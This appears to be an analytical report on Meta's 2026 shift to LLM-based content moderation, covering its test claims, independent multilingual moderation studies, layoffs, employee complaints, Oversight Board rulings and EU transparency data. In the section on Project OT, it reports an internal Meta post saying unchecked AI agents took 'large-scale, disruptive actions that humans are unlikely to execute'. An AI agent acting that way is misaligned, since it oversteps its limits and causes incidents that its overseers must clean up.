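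Meta reported using LLMs against adult nudity on Facebook in the first half of 2026. This is the first sign of wider use, because adult nudity is not among the violations that Meta usually lists as most severe. Meta did not say whether the LLMs searched for these posts or only judged posts that users had reported. AI would be widening Meta's search again only if the LLMs were finding the posts themselves.

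## How strong are the test results Meta gives for its new AI systems?

Meta's March 2026 results suggest that its new AI systems can find scams and fake accounts that earlier methods missed. The results are much weaker evidence that AI generally enforces the rules better than people do. Meta chose which results to publish and reported mistakes for only one of them, and the average it gave later was far smaller.

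| Result | Compared with | Count or share of what | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scam attempts found a day | Existing review teams, which had not caught them | A count, with no total | How many attempts scammers make, and how much harmless activity the AI blocked |
| User reports of the most impersonated celebrities down by over 80% | Presumably, reports before Meta used the AI | Reports about an unstated number of celebrities | How many genuine accounts the AI removed |
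| Twice as much adult sexual solicitation caught, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | Review teams | Unclear | What "mistake rate" means, and whether people and AI checked the same posts |
| Views of ads with scams and other serious violations down by 7% | Presumably, views without the AI | Views of violating ads | How many honest ads the AI blocked |
| Languages covered that 98% of people online speak | Earlier coverage of about 80 languages | People online | How accurate the AI is in any of them |

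Meta gave no sample sizes, dates or countries for these results, and did not break any of them down by language. It also did not say who decided which posts really broke the rules. Meta compares each system with its most experienced reviewers. If their decisions count as the correct answers, the AI can at best equal them, and the "review teams" the AI beat would be Meta's ordinary reviewers.

### Scams, fake celebrities and ads

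In the 5,000 daily scam attempts, scammers tried to trick people into giving away their login details. The number is hard to judge without knowing how many such attempts scammers make in total. If they make 10,000 a day, the AI stops half of them, but if they make a million, it stops one in 200. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, or about 436,000 a day. Ads and login scams are different, but 5,000 a day is a small part of Meta's work against fraud.

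Meta compared the AI only with review teams. Software already did much of Meta's enforcement, so a cheaper automated tool might also have caught a scam attempt that no team had caught. Stopping an attempt doesn't always protect the intended victim, because the scammer can try again. In its September threat report, Meta (2026) conceded that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them", and described signs that scam operations in Southeast Asia were moving to new places under pressure.

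The fall in reports of celebrity impersonation is more informative, since it reflects what users noticed instead of how much the AI removed. Meta said in its newsroom post that the AI "helped" reduce reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, but on its Transparency Center page it said that AI had reduced reports of "high-profile impersonation" by 80%. The first claim is more cautious about the AI's role and covers a narrower group.

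The drop in reports for that group may also overstate the system's effect. If Meta picked the celebrities when impersonation of them was at its worst, reports would probably have fallen somewhat without any new system, though hardly by 80%. Impersonators could also have moved on to less famous people. Meta gave no figure for genuine accounts removed by mistake, such as those of fans or people who share a celebrity's name.

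The 7% fall in views of bad ads is the smallest of the March results but perhaps the most useful, because it measures what people saw and Meta obtained it after testing the system "more broadly". To interpret it, readers would need to know whether Meta ran the AI on some ads and left similar ones alone. If Meta only compared two periods, scammers buying fewer ads could explain the fall.

Meta's fourth example about fraud and account security has no performance figure. In it, the AI detected an account takeover, which shows that the system can combine several clues but not how often it does so correctly.

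### The solicitation result

The result for adult sexual solicitation is the only one in which Meta reported both what the AI caught and how often it was wrong. Suppose reviewers correctly remove 100 posts and wrongly remove 20. If "mistake rate" means the share of removals that are wrong, theirs is 20 out of 120, or 16.7%. A rate 60% lower is 6.7%. If the AI correctly removes 200 posts and wrongly removes *w*, then:

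w / (200 + w) = 0.067, so w ≈ 14

The AI would then find twice as many violations and also make fewer mistakes, which would be an excellent result.

But "mistake rate" can also mean the share of harmless posts that a system removes. Suppose the reviewers checked 10,000 harmless posts, so that their 20 wrongful removals are a rate of 0.2%. The AI's rate would be 0.08%, and the number of wrongful removals would depend on how many harmless posts it checked:

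| | Harmless posts checked | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| AI, if the rate is a share of removals | Any number | 200 | 14 | 93% |
| AI, if the rate is a share of harmless posts | 10,000 | 200 | 8 | 96% |
| AI, if the rate is a share of harmless posts | 100,000 | 200 | 80 | 71% |

In the last row, the AI wrongly removes four times as many posts as the reviewers did, and its removals are less likely to be correct. Meta could still truthfully say its mistake rate had fallen by 60%. This case is realistic because software can check far more posts than people can. Meta wrote that the result meant "protecting more people from wrongful enforcement", which would be true in the second and third rows but not in the last.

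The finding that the AI caught twice as many violations as human reviewers is ambiguous for the same reason. If both judged the same posts, the reviewers must have missed at least half of the violations, which would be a serious failure of human review and a strong argument for the new system. If the AI checked more posts, it may have found more violations without being any better at judging posts. Faster enforcement would still be useful, but Meta could have achieved some of it by hiring more reviewers.

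### A much smaller average

In June 2026 Meta began giving a broader result. In internal tests, LLMs made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations, according to a Financial Times report cited by heise. The Decoder reported that the tests had taken place since March. Meta repeated both figures in November, in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, and attributed them to its "latest tests".

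Applying these percentages to the same imaginary reviewers shows how far the average is from the solicitation result:

| | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| AI, using the average | 110 | 17 to 19 | About 86% |
| AI, using the solicitation result | 200 | 14 | 93% |

The range in the second row allows for either 13% fewer wrongful removals or a 13% lower share of removals that are wrong. Meta may have meant something else. If "mistakes" also include violations left online, the two figures partly measure the same thing, because a system that finds more violations leaves fewer of them online.

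The average is a modest improvement over people, though even a small percentage matters at Meta's scale. The March examples gave the impression of a much larger improvement. The most likely explanation is that Meta picked its best results for the announcement. Suppose it tested ten policy areas and weighted them equally. If the AI found 100% more violations than people in one area and 10% more on average, it found no more than people did in the other nine combined. It would have made about 8% fewer mistakes in those nine.

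The gap may have other causes. The March results came from early tests, and Meta may since have moved on to harder kinds of content or compared the AI with better reviewers. The underlying model may also have changed. According to heise, Meta had used Google's Gemini and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta has not said which model produced the 13% and 10% figures, or whether Muse Spark performs as well as the model it replaced. It also has not explained why its latest tests in November gave the same two numbers it reported in June.

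An average also doesn't show that the systems meet Meta's condition for AI-first enforcement, that they consistently do better in all of its tests. An AI that found 30% more violations than people in half of the policy areas and 10% fewer in the other half would still find 10% more on average (if the areas had equal weight). Meta would need to publish results for each area to rule this out. Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta had too few metrics for judging the systems, which Meta disputed.

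### Languages

Meta's claim about languages describes what the systems can process, and Meta gave no accuracy figures. It also reported its earlier coverage as a number of languages and its current coverage as a share of people, so the two are not directly comparable. The 80 or so languages covered earlier probably included most of the world's largest, so the share of people who gained coverage may be small. Someone who posts in a minor language but also speaks English could count as covered whether or not the systems can process the minor language.

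Independent research gives good reason to separate coverage from accuracy. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five openly available moderation systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual models built for moderation. They used public test cases in which similar wording is harmful in one sentence and harmless in another. For example, a swear word can express hostility to women or enthusiasm for an idea.

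They measured how often each system ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing would score 50%, and compared that score with the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases. The systems scored lower than the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The comparison favored the systems, because they only had to rank cases correctly while the people had to make a yes-or-no decision on each.

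More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, which widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages. Meta's average could likewise improve because of gains in English or Spanish while speakers of other languages see little benefit.

Sabadin and colleagues also found that if researchers count only wrongful flags, a system can appear fairest in the language it understands worst. A system that recognizes little in a language may flag very little, so it makes few wrongful flags but leaves abuse online. A low rate of wrongful flags in a small language would therefore be reassuring only alongside a figure for missed violations.

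Translation can add its own errors. In *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), a mistranslation turned a vulgar Spanish insult into the less hostile "What bad people!" The study's best model for English, OpenAI's now outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo, had 87% precision and recall. The best score for Urdu, from the larger Qwen 2.5 model, was 81% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

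These scores look high partly because the researchers used balanced data, in which hateful posts are about as common as harmless ones. With 500 of each, the English result means about 435 correct flags and 65 wrong ones, so the model flags 13% of harmless posts. In the Bluesky test, only 2.7% of random posts were harmful. At the same error rates, 10,000 such posts would produce about 235 correct flags and 1,265 wrong ones, so only about 16% of flags would be correct. Meta's results need the same caution because the company did not say how common violations were in its test data.

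### Comparisons with human reviewers

Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes and misses fewer violations than human reviewers goes further than the results of an outside comparison from the previous year. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested models that process both images and text on brand safety, meaning whether content is suitable to appear beside a company's ads. Human reviewers had higher combined scores for precision and recall in all three categories tested: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and material for children.

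The Gemini models nevertheless found about as many relevant items as people did. On death, injury and conflict, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a recall of 95%, compared with 96% for the reviewers. In the other two categories, the Gemini models matched or exceeded human recall, so their lower combined scores there must come from lower precision, meaning a larger share of their flags were wrong. The study recommended using AI as a first filter and having people check its results, which is closer to Meta's 2025 approach than to AI-first enforcement.

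The study is a poor guide to the accuracy of Meta's systems today, because models have improved a great deal since then and Meta can train its own on millions of past decisions. But it does show why a system's recall is weak evidence of whether it can replace reviewers, and why Meta's figures for scams and impersonation are incomplete without a count of mistakes.

All such comparisons also depend on who decides the correct answer. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), five people with research backgrounds in language technology labeled the same examples as safe, unsafe or uncertain under three criteria. On average, pairs of labelers agreed 70%, 71% or 83% of the time, depending on the criterion. The language models tested also performed unevenly, and often missed unsafe content under two of the three criteria.

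If two trained people disagree on 17 to 30 posts in every 100, an advantage of a few points can depend on whose labels the testers use. In the example above, Meta's average raised precision by only about three points. Meta's reviewers may agree with each other more often, since its rules are far more detailed than a general idea of safety. Meta could settle this by publishing how often its experts agree, but it has not.

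The people a post affects may also disagree with Meta's experts. Chance and Chang tested AI systems on 100 posts for each of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. Eight AI systems failed to match the community members' judgments, including Meta's general model Llama 3.1 and its moderation model Llama Guard 3. Models built for moderation had no clear advantage over general ones.

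The test was somewhat unfair to Llama Guard, which labels a post safe or unsafe and gives a hazard category, but does not assess whether a slur is reclaimed. The researchers counted every "unsafe" label as a judgment that the slur was hateful, even though something else in the post might have triggered it. Meta has not said that it uses either model to enforce its rules on Facebook or Instagram. But in the study, Meta's models had trouble with the kind of context that the company now says its systems understand.

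### How far the independent research applies to Meta

Most of these studies tested text with little or no information about the person who posted it. Meta can also give its systems the account's profile details, posting history and login locations. This information probably helps most with scams and impersonation, where the account is often more revealing than the text. The independent results may therefore considerably understate how well Meta's systems deal with fraud.

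Outside researchers can do little to test that. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset, in any language, that pairs scams or grooming messages with harmless messages in similar words. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult grooming a child or from an older sister planning a surprise. This leaves few independent tests in the area where Meta makes its strongest claims.

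The research is more relevant to hateful speech, irony and slang, where a system has to understand what a post means. LLMs can be sensitive to how staff word their instructions, but there is some encouraging evidence on this weakness. *The Gray Area* (2026) tested six models on rules from Reddit communities, using eleven versions of the instructions, and found that larger models were less sensitive to the choice of version. Meta's systems may therefore be more consistent than the small models in many academic tests, though they could still make the same mistakes consistently.

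### Fraud and political speech

None of the March results concerns hate speech, bullying or political posts, which were at the center of the dispute over the 2025 changes. Most concern fraud, which Meta had never stopped looking for. In May 2025 Meta said it was "continuing to focus" its proactive enforcement on illegal and high-severity violations. The new systems' best results therefore came in an area Meta had kept scanning, and can't show whether AI could safely bring back the scanning Meta gave up elsewhere.

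Fraud detection is also easier to test. A shop's web address is either genuine or fake, and a celebrity can confirm which accounts are real. Whether a post about immigrants counts as an attack or a political opinion depends on Meta's rules, which the company changed in January 2025. An AI system could apply the new rules perfectly and still leave up posts that critics of the overhaul consider hateful.

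Meta has not said whether the 13% and 10% averages include hate speech. In the November statement that gave them, it also called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation "baseless", but an average cannot show whether those claims are true. If the reviewers' mistakes were split evenly between two political sides, and the AI made 30% fewer mistakes on one side's posts and 4% more on the other's, it would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall.

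## What happened as AI took over review work in 2026?

Meta moved much faster in 2026 than its March announcement had suggested. It had promised to phase in the new systems "over the next few years". On 25 June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. For some types of content, the company hoped to cut human review by more than 90% by the end of the year.

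### Half of human review requests by June

Four people familiar with the plan described it to the newspaper, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a summary on the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The plan covers advertisements as well as posts.

The 50% is a share of the work that would otherwise have gone to people, not of all enforcement. Software already made most removals, including 81% of those on Facebook in the European Union in the first half of 2025. If LLMs handled half of the other 19%, people would still make about one in ten removals. This estimate is rough because reviewers also look at posts that stay up.

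Summaries of the report give different dates for when LLMs reached the halfway mark. The Decoder dated it to 2025, but the Chinese summary and a fuller Ukrainian one, Економічна правда's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом*, both give it as "this year", meaning 2026. The later date fits Meta's documents better, since Meta described its LLM work as tests in December 2025 and said in March 2026 that it was beginning to deploy the new systems.

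LLMs therefore probably took over half of the requests within six months. If much of that happened before 19 March, Meta was already well into the change when it announced it as a plan for the coming years. If most of it happened afterwards, the change took about three months. Either way, Meta had gone well beyond the "experimenting" it described in March.

The fast rollout does not in itself break Meta's promise, which made AI-first enforcement depend on test results, so a model that passed early could start early. Meta may also have begun with the easiest work, since LLMs had been clearing harmless posts from review queues since 2025. But one insider told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Meta rejected similar internal criticism, according to heise.

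Some outlets overstated the 90% target, which applied to requests for review, not employees. Економічна правда's summary describes 90% only as a possibility for some content types. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* reported that Meta would replace more than 90% of its content review employees for certain types of content. Social Media Today (2026) left out the restriction to certain types and concluded that AI would soon make virtually all decisions on posts and ads.

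The overall share of requests that LLMs handle could be much lower than 90%. Suppose the types of content with the 90% target account for 40 of every 100 requests, and LLMs handle half of the other 60. Even if LLMs met the target, people would still handle 34 of the 100.

The number of reviewers Meta needs would not fall in proportion to the number of requests, because the cases left for people are likely to be harder. Suppose 60 simple requests take one minute each and 40 difficult ones take six minutes each, for a total of 300 minutes. If LLMs take over 50 of the simple requests, reviewers would have half as many requests but still 250 minutes of work. If Meta also halved the number of reviewers, each remaining reviewer would have two-thirds more work than before.

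Meta's enforcement report for the first half of 2026 doesn't give the share of reviews that LLMs handle. Accounts published in November about staff complaints don't update the June figure, so they don't show whether Meta was close to its year-end target.

### Savings and a change of model

The Financial Times reported that LLM review could save Meta billions of dollars a year and linked the plan to a wider effort to offset Zuckerberg's spending on AI. Meta replied that its aim was to make better use of a fast-developing technology, not to save money, and pointed to its test results.

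The savings would pay for only a small part of Meta's AI spending. The company plans to invest at least $130 billion in AI chips and infrastructure in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Even savings of $5 billion a year would cover less than 4% of that.

Meta probably wanted both to reduce mistakes and to save money. Saving money better explains why it would want to remove most human review of some content within a year, because an average of 13% fewer mistakes is a modest gain. Quality could still justify some hurry if the models are better than reviewers, since each month of delay would mean avoidable mistakes.

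During the rollout, Meta also switched from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark for both moderation and customer support. Muse Spark is the first in a series of models from Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Using its own model probably makes Meta less dependent on a competitor and may lower the cost of each review.

The switch carries some risk because the Bluesky test showed that two models can apply the same rule differently. Under the conditions Meta set in March, Muse Spark should have needed to pass its own comparison with expert reviewers, which Meta would have had to carry out while rapidly expanding its use of LLMs.

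### Layoffs and outside reviewers

On 20 May 2026 Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, and in the same week moved 7,000 people into AI roles. The layoffs included staff from its integrity teams, which deal with abuse of its platforms, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a blog post by the digital rights network APC.

In August, Reuters published an investigation into the plan behind the layoffs, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* summarizes the investigation in detail. Meta's leaders drew up the plan in January and called it Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of staff would supervise it. Meta planned one round of layoffs for May and another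 for November, but Zuckerberg called off the November round a few hours before the May round took effect.

Meta confirmed that some scenarios would have cut certain teams by up to 60%. It declined to name the teams and said it had excluded several major units, so the investigation does not show that Meta planned to cut its review teams by that much. However, Meta described Project OT as partly an effort to cut costs, which weakens its claim that cost was not the reason for automating review.

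Reuters also obtained internal data on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Code changes to Meta's internal platforms rose 220% in a year, while changes that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents increased 40%, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. According to an internal post in April, unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

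These figures mainly concern software development and are weak evidence of how well LLMs judge posts. They matter for enforcement because technical faults can also cause wrongful removals, as the bug in late 2025 did. However, The Next Web's summary mentions only service disruptions and possible data leaks, not enforcement mistakes. In June, intruders also broke into Instagram accounts, about 20,000 by Social Media Today's count, in an incident involving Meta's AI support tool.

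In July Zuckerberg told staff that agents had not improved as fast as expected. Meta had already dropped its second round of layoffs, but about five weeks after that decision the Financial Times reported the ambitious target for review work. Meta may have been more ambitious about review because judging a post against a written rule is a narrower task than running a software project, and easier to test.

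The enforcement plan affected outside reviewers first. heise reported that it would initially affect mainly firms whose contracts Meta did not renew, and The Decoder reported that layoffs had already begun, especially among contractors. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, reported that more than 1,000 jobs in Dublin were at risk, including 720 at a contractor for content moderation and AI training.

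RMIT also reported that more than 1,000 people in Kenya lost their jobs when Meta ended a contract in February. They were annotators, who label data for training AI, and this happened before Meta announced its enforcement plan. Their case shows how quickly Meta can drop a contractor, but not how many content reviewers the plan has displaced.

Some of the lost work harmed the people who did it. Moderators for Meta, TikTok and YouTube have reported having to watch beheadings and child sexual abuse, and 140 former moderators at one firm were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder, according to RMIT. Automating the review of graphic content would spare others this experience, but it doesn't help people who have already suffered it and now lose their income. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, called this a "no-win situation" for Meta that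 follows from its own decisions to make its platforms so large.

### What employees described in November

On 25 November the Guardian published complaints from several unnamed Meta employees. One said moderation now ran on "skeleton teams", and the newspaper reported that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Harrison Dupré wrote that some teams still had two-thirds of their staff, but in the Guardian passage quoted by Heer, two-thirds is the share lost. One employee had tried several times to raise a problem with a team, then found that the whole team was gone.

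A company-wide layoff of 10% cannot by itself explain losses this large. Meta may have cut review teams much more heavily than others, or moved many of their members to other work. It was also reorganizing some units into groups of three to five people, so some of the missing teams may have been split up and reassigned. Whatever the explanation, the result may be much the same for someone who needs help with a wrongful removal.

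Meta had also promised in March to strengthen its own specialist team as it relied less on vendors. But in November one employee said the company was cutting both lower-paid contractors and full-time staff who handled complex cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). In the statements that Bot Mutiny and Harrison Dupré quoted, Meta answered questions about bias and accuracy but did not address the size of its teams.

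The employees also said AI often removed posts that should have stayed up because it missed nuance, especially in languages other than English. One added that because software works faster than people, it can make mistakes on a larger scale. Harrison Dupré also wrote that Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users had reported them. Her article does not establish whether software or people made those decisions.

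Human review outside English had often been poor too. During anti-Muslim violence in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, according to a consultancy that Meta hired to investigate. In 2024 researchers submitted 22 test ads containing anti-Muslim abuse, in English and four Indian languages, and Meta approved 14 of them. APC uses these cases to argue that Meta should not weaken its integrity teams. They also show that in some languages AI could make many mistakes and still be an improvement.

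The employees said mistakes had become harder to correct. Even people with a contact inside Meta struggled to reach someone who could help with a complicated case. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in July that people who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI. This seems to conflict with Meta's promise that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but they could both be true if AI handles the first stage and many users never get beyond it.

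The employees also said they could not rule out political considerations in the design of Meta's systems, which is a much weaker claim than saying they had seen bias. One said AI gave the company "plausible deniability". The employees cited a change in late 2023 that sharply limited the reach of posts by people in Palestine, but it came well before the 2026 rollout, so it is not evidence that the new systems are biased.

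Meta denied political bias and said the same rules applied to everyone. On the Palestinian example, it said it had commissioned independent human rights work and had since introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to reviewers likely to understand the dialect. That system depends on having enough of these reviewers, which makes the reported staff cuts more important.

### Repro Uncensored's count of account takedowns

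The Guardian also cited figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors digital censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), a summary by the news site bdnews24. The monthly average rose from about 18 to about 110.

An increase this large deserves investigation, but it could have several causes. Neither bdnews24 nor Bot Mutiny explains how the group found or checked its cases. If the group relies on users to come forward, its count would rise as more people heard of it, even if Meta disabled no more accounts than before. The group would also find more cases in a country where it searched harder.

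It is also unclear whether the group counted accounts or incidents. bdnews24 refers to account takedowns, while Bot Mutiny refers to takedown "incidents", and the Guardian described some incidents as mass takedowns affecting dozens of accounts. The figure of 657 could therefore mean 657 accounts or many more.

Repro Uncensored's count cannot give an error rate for the whole platform. That would require knowing how many accounts Meta disabled in the same period and how many of those decisions were wrong, preferably from a random sample. The group's cases are not a random sample, and some of the takedowns may have been correct under Meta's rules.

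The count also cannot show that AI was responsible, since an account may disappear because of an LLM, an older classifier, a reviewer or a government order. The count for early 2026 begins more than two months before Meta announced the new systems. Monthly figures would show whether the increase came before or after the announcement, but even an increase right after it would not prove that the new systems were the cause.

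Brazil is an example of the difficulty. Repro Uncensored said Instagram had restricted or suspended accounts that supported President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva during the election runoff. According to Bot Mutiny, Meta replied that valid court orders or election rules had required most of its takedowns in Brazil. If so, AI may have had little to do with them. The runoff took place in October, so these cases are not part of the 657.

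### Can the employees and Meta both be right?

The employees are in a good position to know that teams have shrunk and that it is harder to find someone to fix a mistake. Their complaints to the Guardian resemble what staff told the Financial Times five months earlier, although the newspapers may have spoken to some of the same people. The employees know less about how often the systems are wrong overall, because they are more likely to see difficult cases and failures than routine correct decisions.

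Meta's data is better suited to measuring overall accuracy, even though the company collects it itself. At the end of June 2026, Meta's enforcement precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so there was no sign of a general collapse in accuracy. However, the employees' complaints appeared five months later, and Meta may have expanded its use of LLMs considerably in between.

A stable average can also hide a serious decline in one language. Suppose a language accounts for 2% of Facebook removals and its precision falls from 91% to 71%. If precision elsewhere stays at 91%, the overall figure falls only to 90.6%, which Meta could still report as "around 91%". With 365 million removals in a quarter, the lowest total consistent with the press figures for late 2025, the drop in that one language would mean almost 1.5 million more wrongful removals. Meta acknowledges on its page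 about precision that even a small decrease can mean many more mistakes.

Meta's precision figures may also leave out wrongly disabled accounts, because they are based on samples of content. Those accounts are central to both Constantin's report and Repro Uncensored's count, and losing an account usually matters more to a user than losing a post.

The employees may also be blaming the new systems for the old ones' mistakes. The Guardian described Meta's enforcement as a mix of LLMs and older algorithms that even its staff found opaque. An employee who sees a harmless post disappear may not know which part of the system removed it. So LLMs could be more accurate than human reviewers, as Meta says, while automated enforcement as a whole still makes many mistakes.

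Finally, precision does not measure how long a mistake lasts. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts and Meta restores each after two days, for a total of 200 days offline. If AI makes 13% fewer mistakes but Meta takes four days to correct each one, the 87 removed posts are offline for a total of 348 days, or 74% longer.

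## Who can check Meta's claims and correct its errors?

Outside bodies can overturn some of Meta's individual decisions, but Meta supplies almost all the evidence on how accurate its enforcement is overall. Users in the European Union have the strongest rights because EU law requires Meta to publish data and let people challenge its decisions. Elsewhere, people depend mainly on Meta's own appeals process and the Oversight Board, which takes few cases.

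### What the Oversight Board asked for

The board's four co-chairs, including Aswad, responded to the AI plan within days. They welcomed its possible benefits for users and reviewers but wanted Meta to collect and assess more data during the change, publish its findings and accept independent oversight.

They asked for regular audits of how the models perform in real use, with people helping to retrain the models. They also wanted Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so that outsiders could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. One of their worries was that LLMs would in effect decide what people may say, even though human rights might not be central to how the models work.

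The two averages Meta has released since then fall well short of this request because they are not broken down by language, country or type of content.

The Oversight Board cannot force Meta to publish more. According to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out the board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up, but the board's recommendations and policy opinions are only advice. Turner (2026) noted in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The board cannot run its own tests on Meta's models. It learns about Meta's systems largely by asking the company questions, so the co-chairs had to request the test results as any outsider would.

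Meta also funds the board. *Meta's Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* (Perez, 2026) reported that the board had recently received more money to continue through 2028. The board has still criticized Meta, as it did in April 2025 over the hasty overhaul. The board's narrow powers are probably a bigger problem than its funding. Even its binding rulings reveal little about Meta's error rate, because it picks cases for their importance and not at random.

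### The ruling on a disabled account

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board issued its first ruling on a permanently disabled account. Meta had referred the case itself, since users cannot appeal account bans to the board. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the board agreed with the ban but criticized how Meta reached it. Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Better automated detection might have helped her, which is a point in favor of Meta's AI plan.

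The board also received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who said they did not understand why Meta had banned them or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation when they had not. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with a grievance are more likely to comment, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are. But they match complaints that board members have received since 2020.

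The board concluded that an appeal is ineffective if it runs the same information through the same automated process again. It said users should be able to explain in writing why a decision is wrong, and that platforms should prioritize human review in borderline cases. These safeguards matter most when a single violation leads to a ban.

Meta went further in March by promising that people would make the final decision on every appeal against a disabled account. The comments probably don't show that Meta has broken this promise. The board took the case on 20 January, according to Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), so many of the comments may date from before March. Later reports of users who could reach only AI are stronger evidence of a problem.

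Meta's rules on bans are also hard to follow. The Oversight Board found that one Meta page gives five strikes as the threshold for a 30-day restriction on posting, while another gives ten. On Instagram, Meta does not temporarily suspend accounts for violations. It only stops them from broadcasting live before it bans them outright, so a mistaken ban seriously harms the user. More accurate AI would reduce such mistakes but leave the penalty just as severe.

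The board said platforms should publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and whether each ban followed one severe violation or a series of strikes. It also wanted the figures broken down by region and language. These figures would supply the totals missing from Repro Uncensored's count of takedowns.

Because the case was a pilot, the board offered principles instead of formal recommendations, which it expects to make in future account cases. Meta had said in January that it would implement the decision, but the board upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. Meta does not appear to have published a response to the wider criticism.

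### What EU law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users and outside experts several ways to check Meta's enforcement:

- Meta must send users a statement of reasons when it restricts their posts or accounts, and must disclose whether it used automation. A public database holds these statements without personal data.
- Meta must report twice a year on its use of automation, including indicators of accuracy and error.
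- Users can complain to Meta free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and automation alone may not make them.
- Users can take a dispute to a certified out-of-court body, although its decisions do not bind Meta.
- Independent auditors check every year whether Meta complies with the law.
- Approved researchers can request data to study risks to the public.

The EU's rule on complaints already required part of what Meta promised about account appeals. It also covers appeals over single posts, which Meta's promise does not. But it requires only that staff supervise the decisions, so AI can still do much of the work on appeals.

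The law also requires Meta to assess the risks of its services, including its moderation systems, every year and before it introduces features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Replacing much of human review arguably counts as such a feature. Meta publishes the assessment results along with its audits, according to its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*. The results could give outsiders a much fuller picture of the new systems than the March announcement did.

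Meta's compliance is in dispute. Weatherbed reported in *Instagram and Facebook are breaking the EU’s illegal content rules* that a preliminary EU decision, which was not a final ruling, found both apps in breach of the law's rules on illegal content, moderation and transparency.

### Automation and reviewers in the EU

Meta's EU reports show how far it relies on software for each kind of violation. The table compares posts that Meta removed from Facebook before the 2025 overhaul with those that Meta removed just after it:

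| Violation | Removed, April–September 2024 | Automated share | Removed, January–June 2025 | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.2 million | 95% | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hate speech (later "hateful conduct") | 1.2 million | 82% | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 0.9 million | 56% | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.6 million | 75% | 0.7 million | 11% |
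| All violations | 49.4 million | 95% | 23.8 million | 81% |

The reports suggest that Meta cut automation sharply in Europe too, although it said its first steps to reduce mistakes were limited to the United States. Demotions for bullying and for violence and incitement also fell by about 99% each. Meta changed several categories between the two reports and may have changed how it counts automation, so the comparison is not exact. The totals in the last row are especially hard to compare because Meta did not name the violations behind most of the 2024 removals.

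People seem to have taken over much of the work that software had done. Bullying removals that Meta did not count as automated almost tripled, from about 407,000 to 1.16 million, and those for violence and incitement more than quadrupled. Much of the human review that Meta now wants to automate may therefore be work that its 2025 changes shifted to people.

Meta also reported that the number of reviewers working in the EU's official languages on Facebook and Instagram rose from about 5,500 to about 7,900. The number of German-language reviewers rose from 406 to 635, while the number of Italian-language reviewers fell from 362 to 343.

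The increase did not last. Social Media Today reported that the number of EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in Meta's report on the first half of the year. If Meta counted them the same way each time, it cut almost a quarter of them within one reporting period and was nearly back to its 2024 level. AI is a likely reason, but Facebook also recorded about 30% fewer reports of bullying and 19% fewer of hate speech than in the previous half-year, so there may have been less to review.

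Some languages had hardly any reviewers even before the cut. In the first half of 2025, Meta had three for Estonian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. It reversed 6.4% of automated removals in Estonian and 6.3% in Irish, compared with 10.7% in English. The lower rates may mean that the software was more accurate in those languages, or that few people at Meta could recognize its mistakes.

### Account appeals in the EU

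The EU reports also cover disabled accounts, which Meta's worldwide precision figures may leave out:

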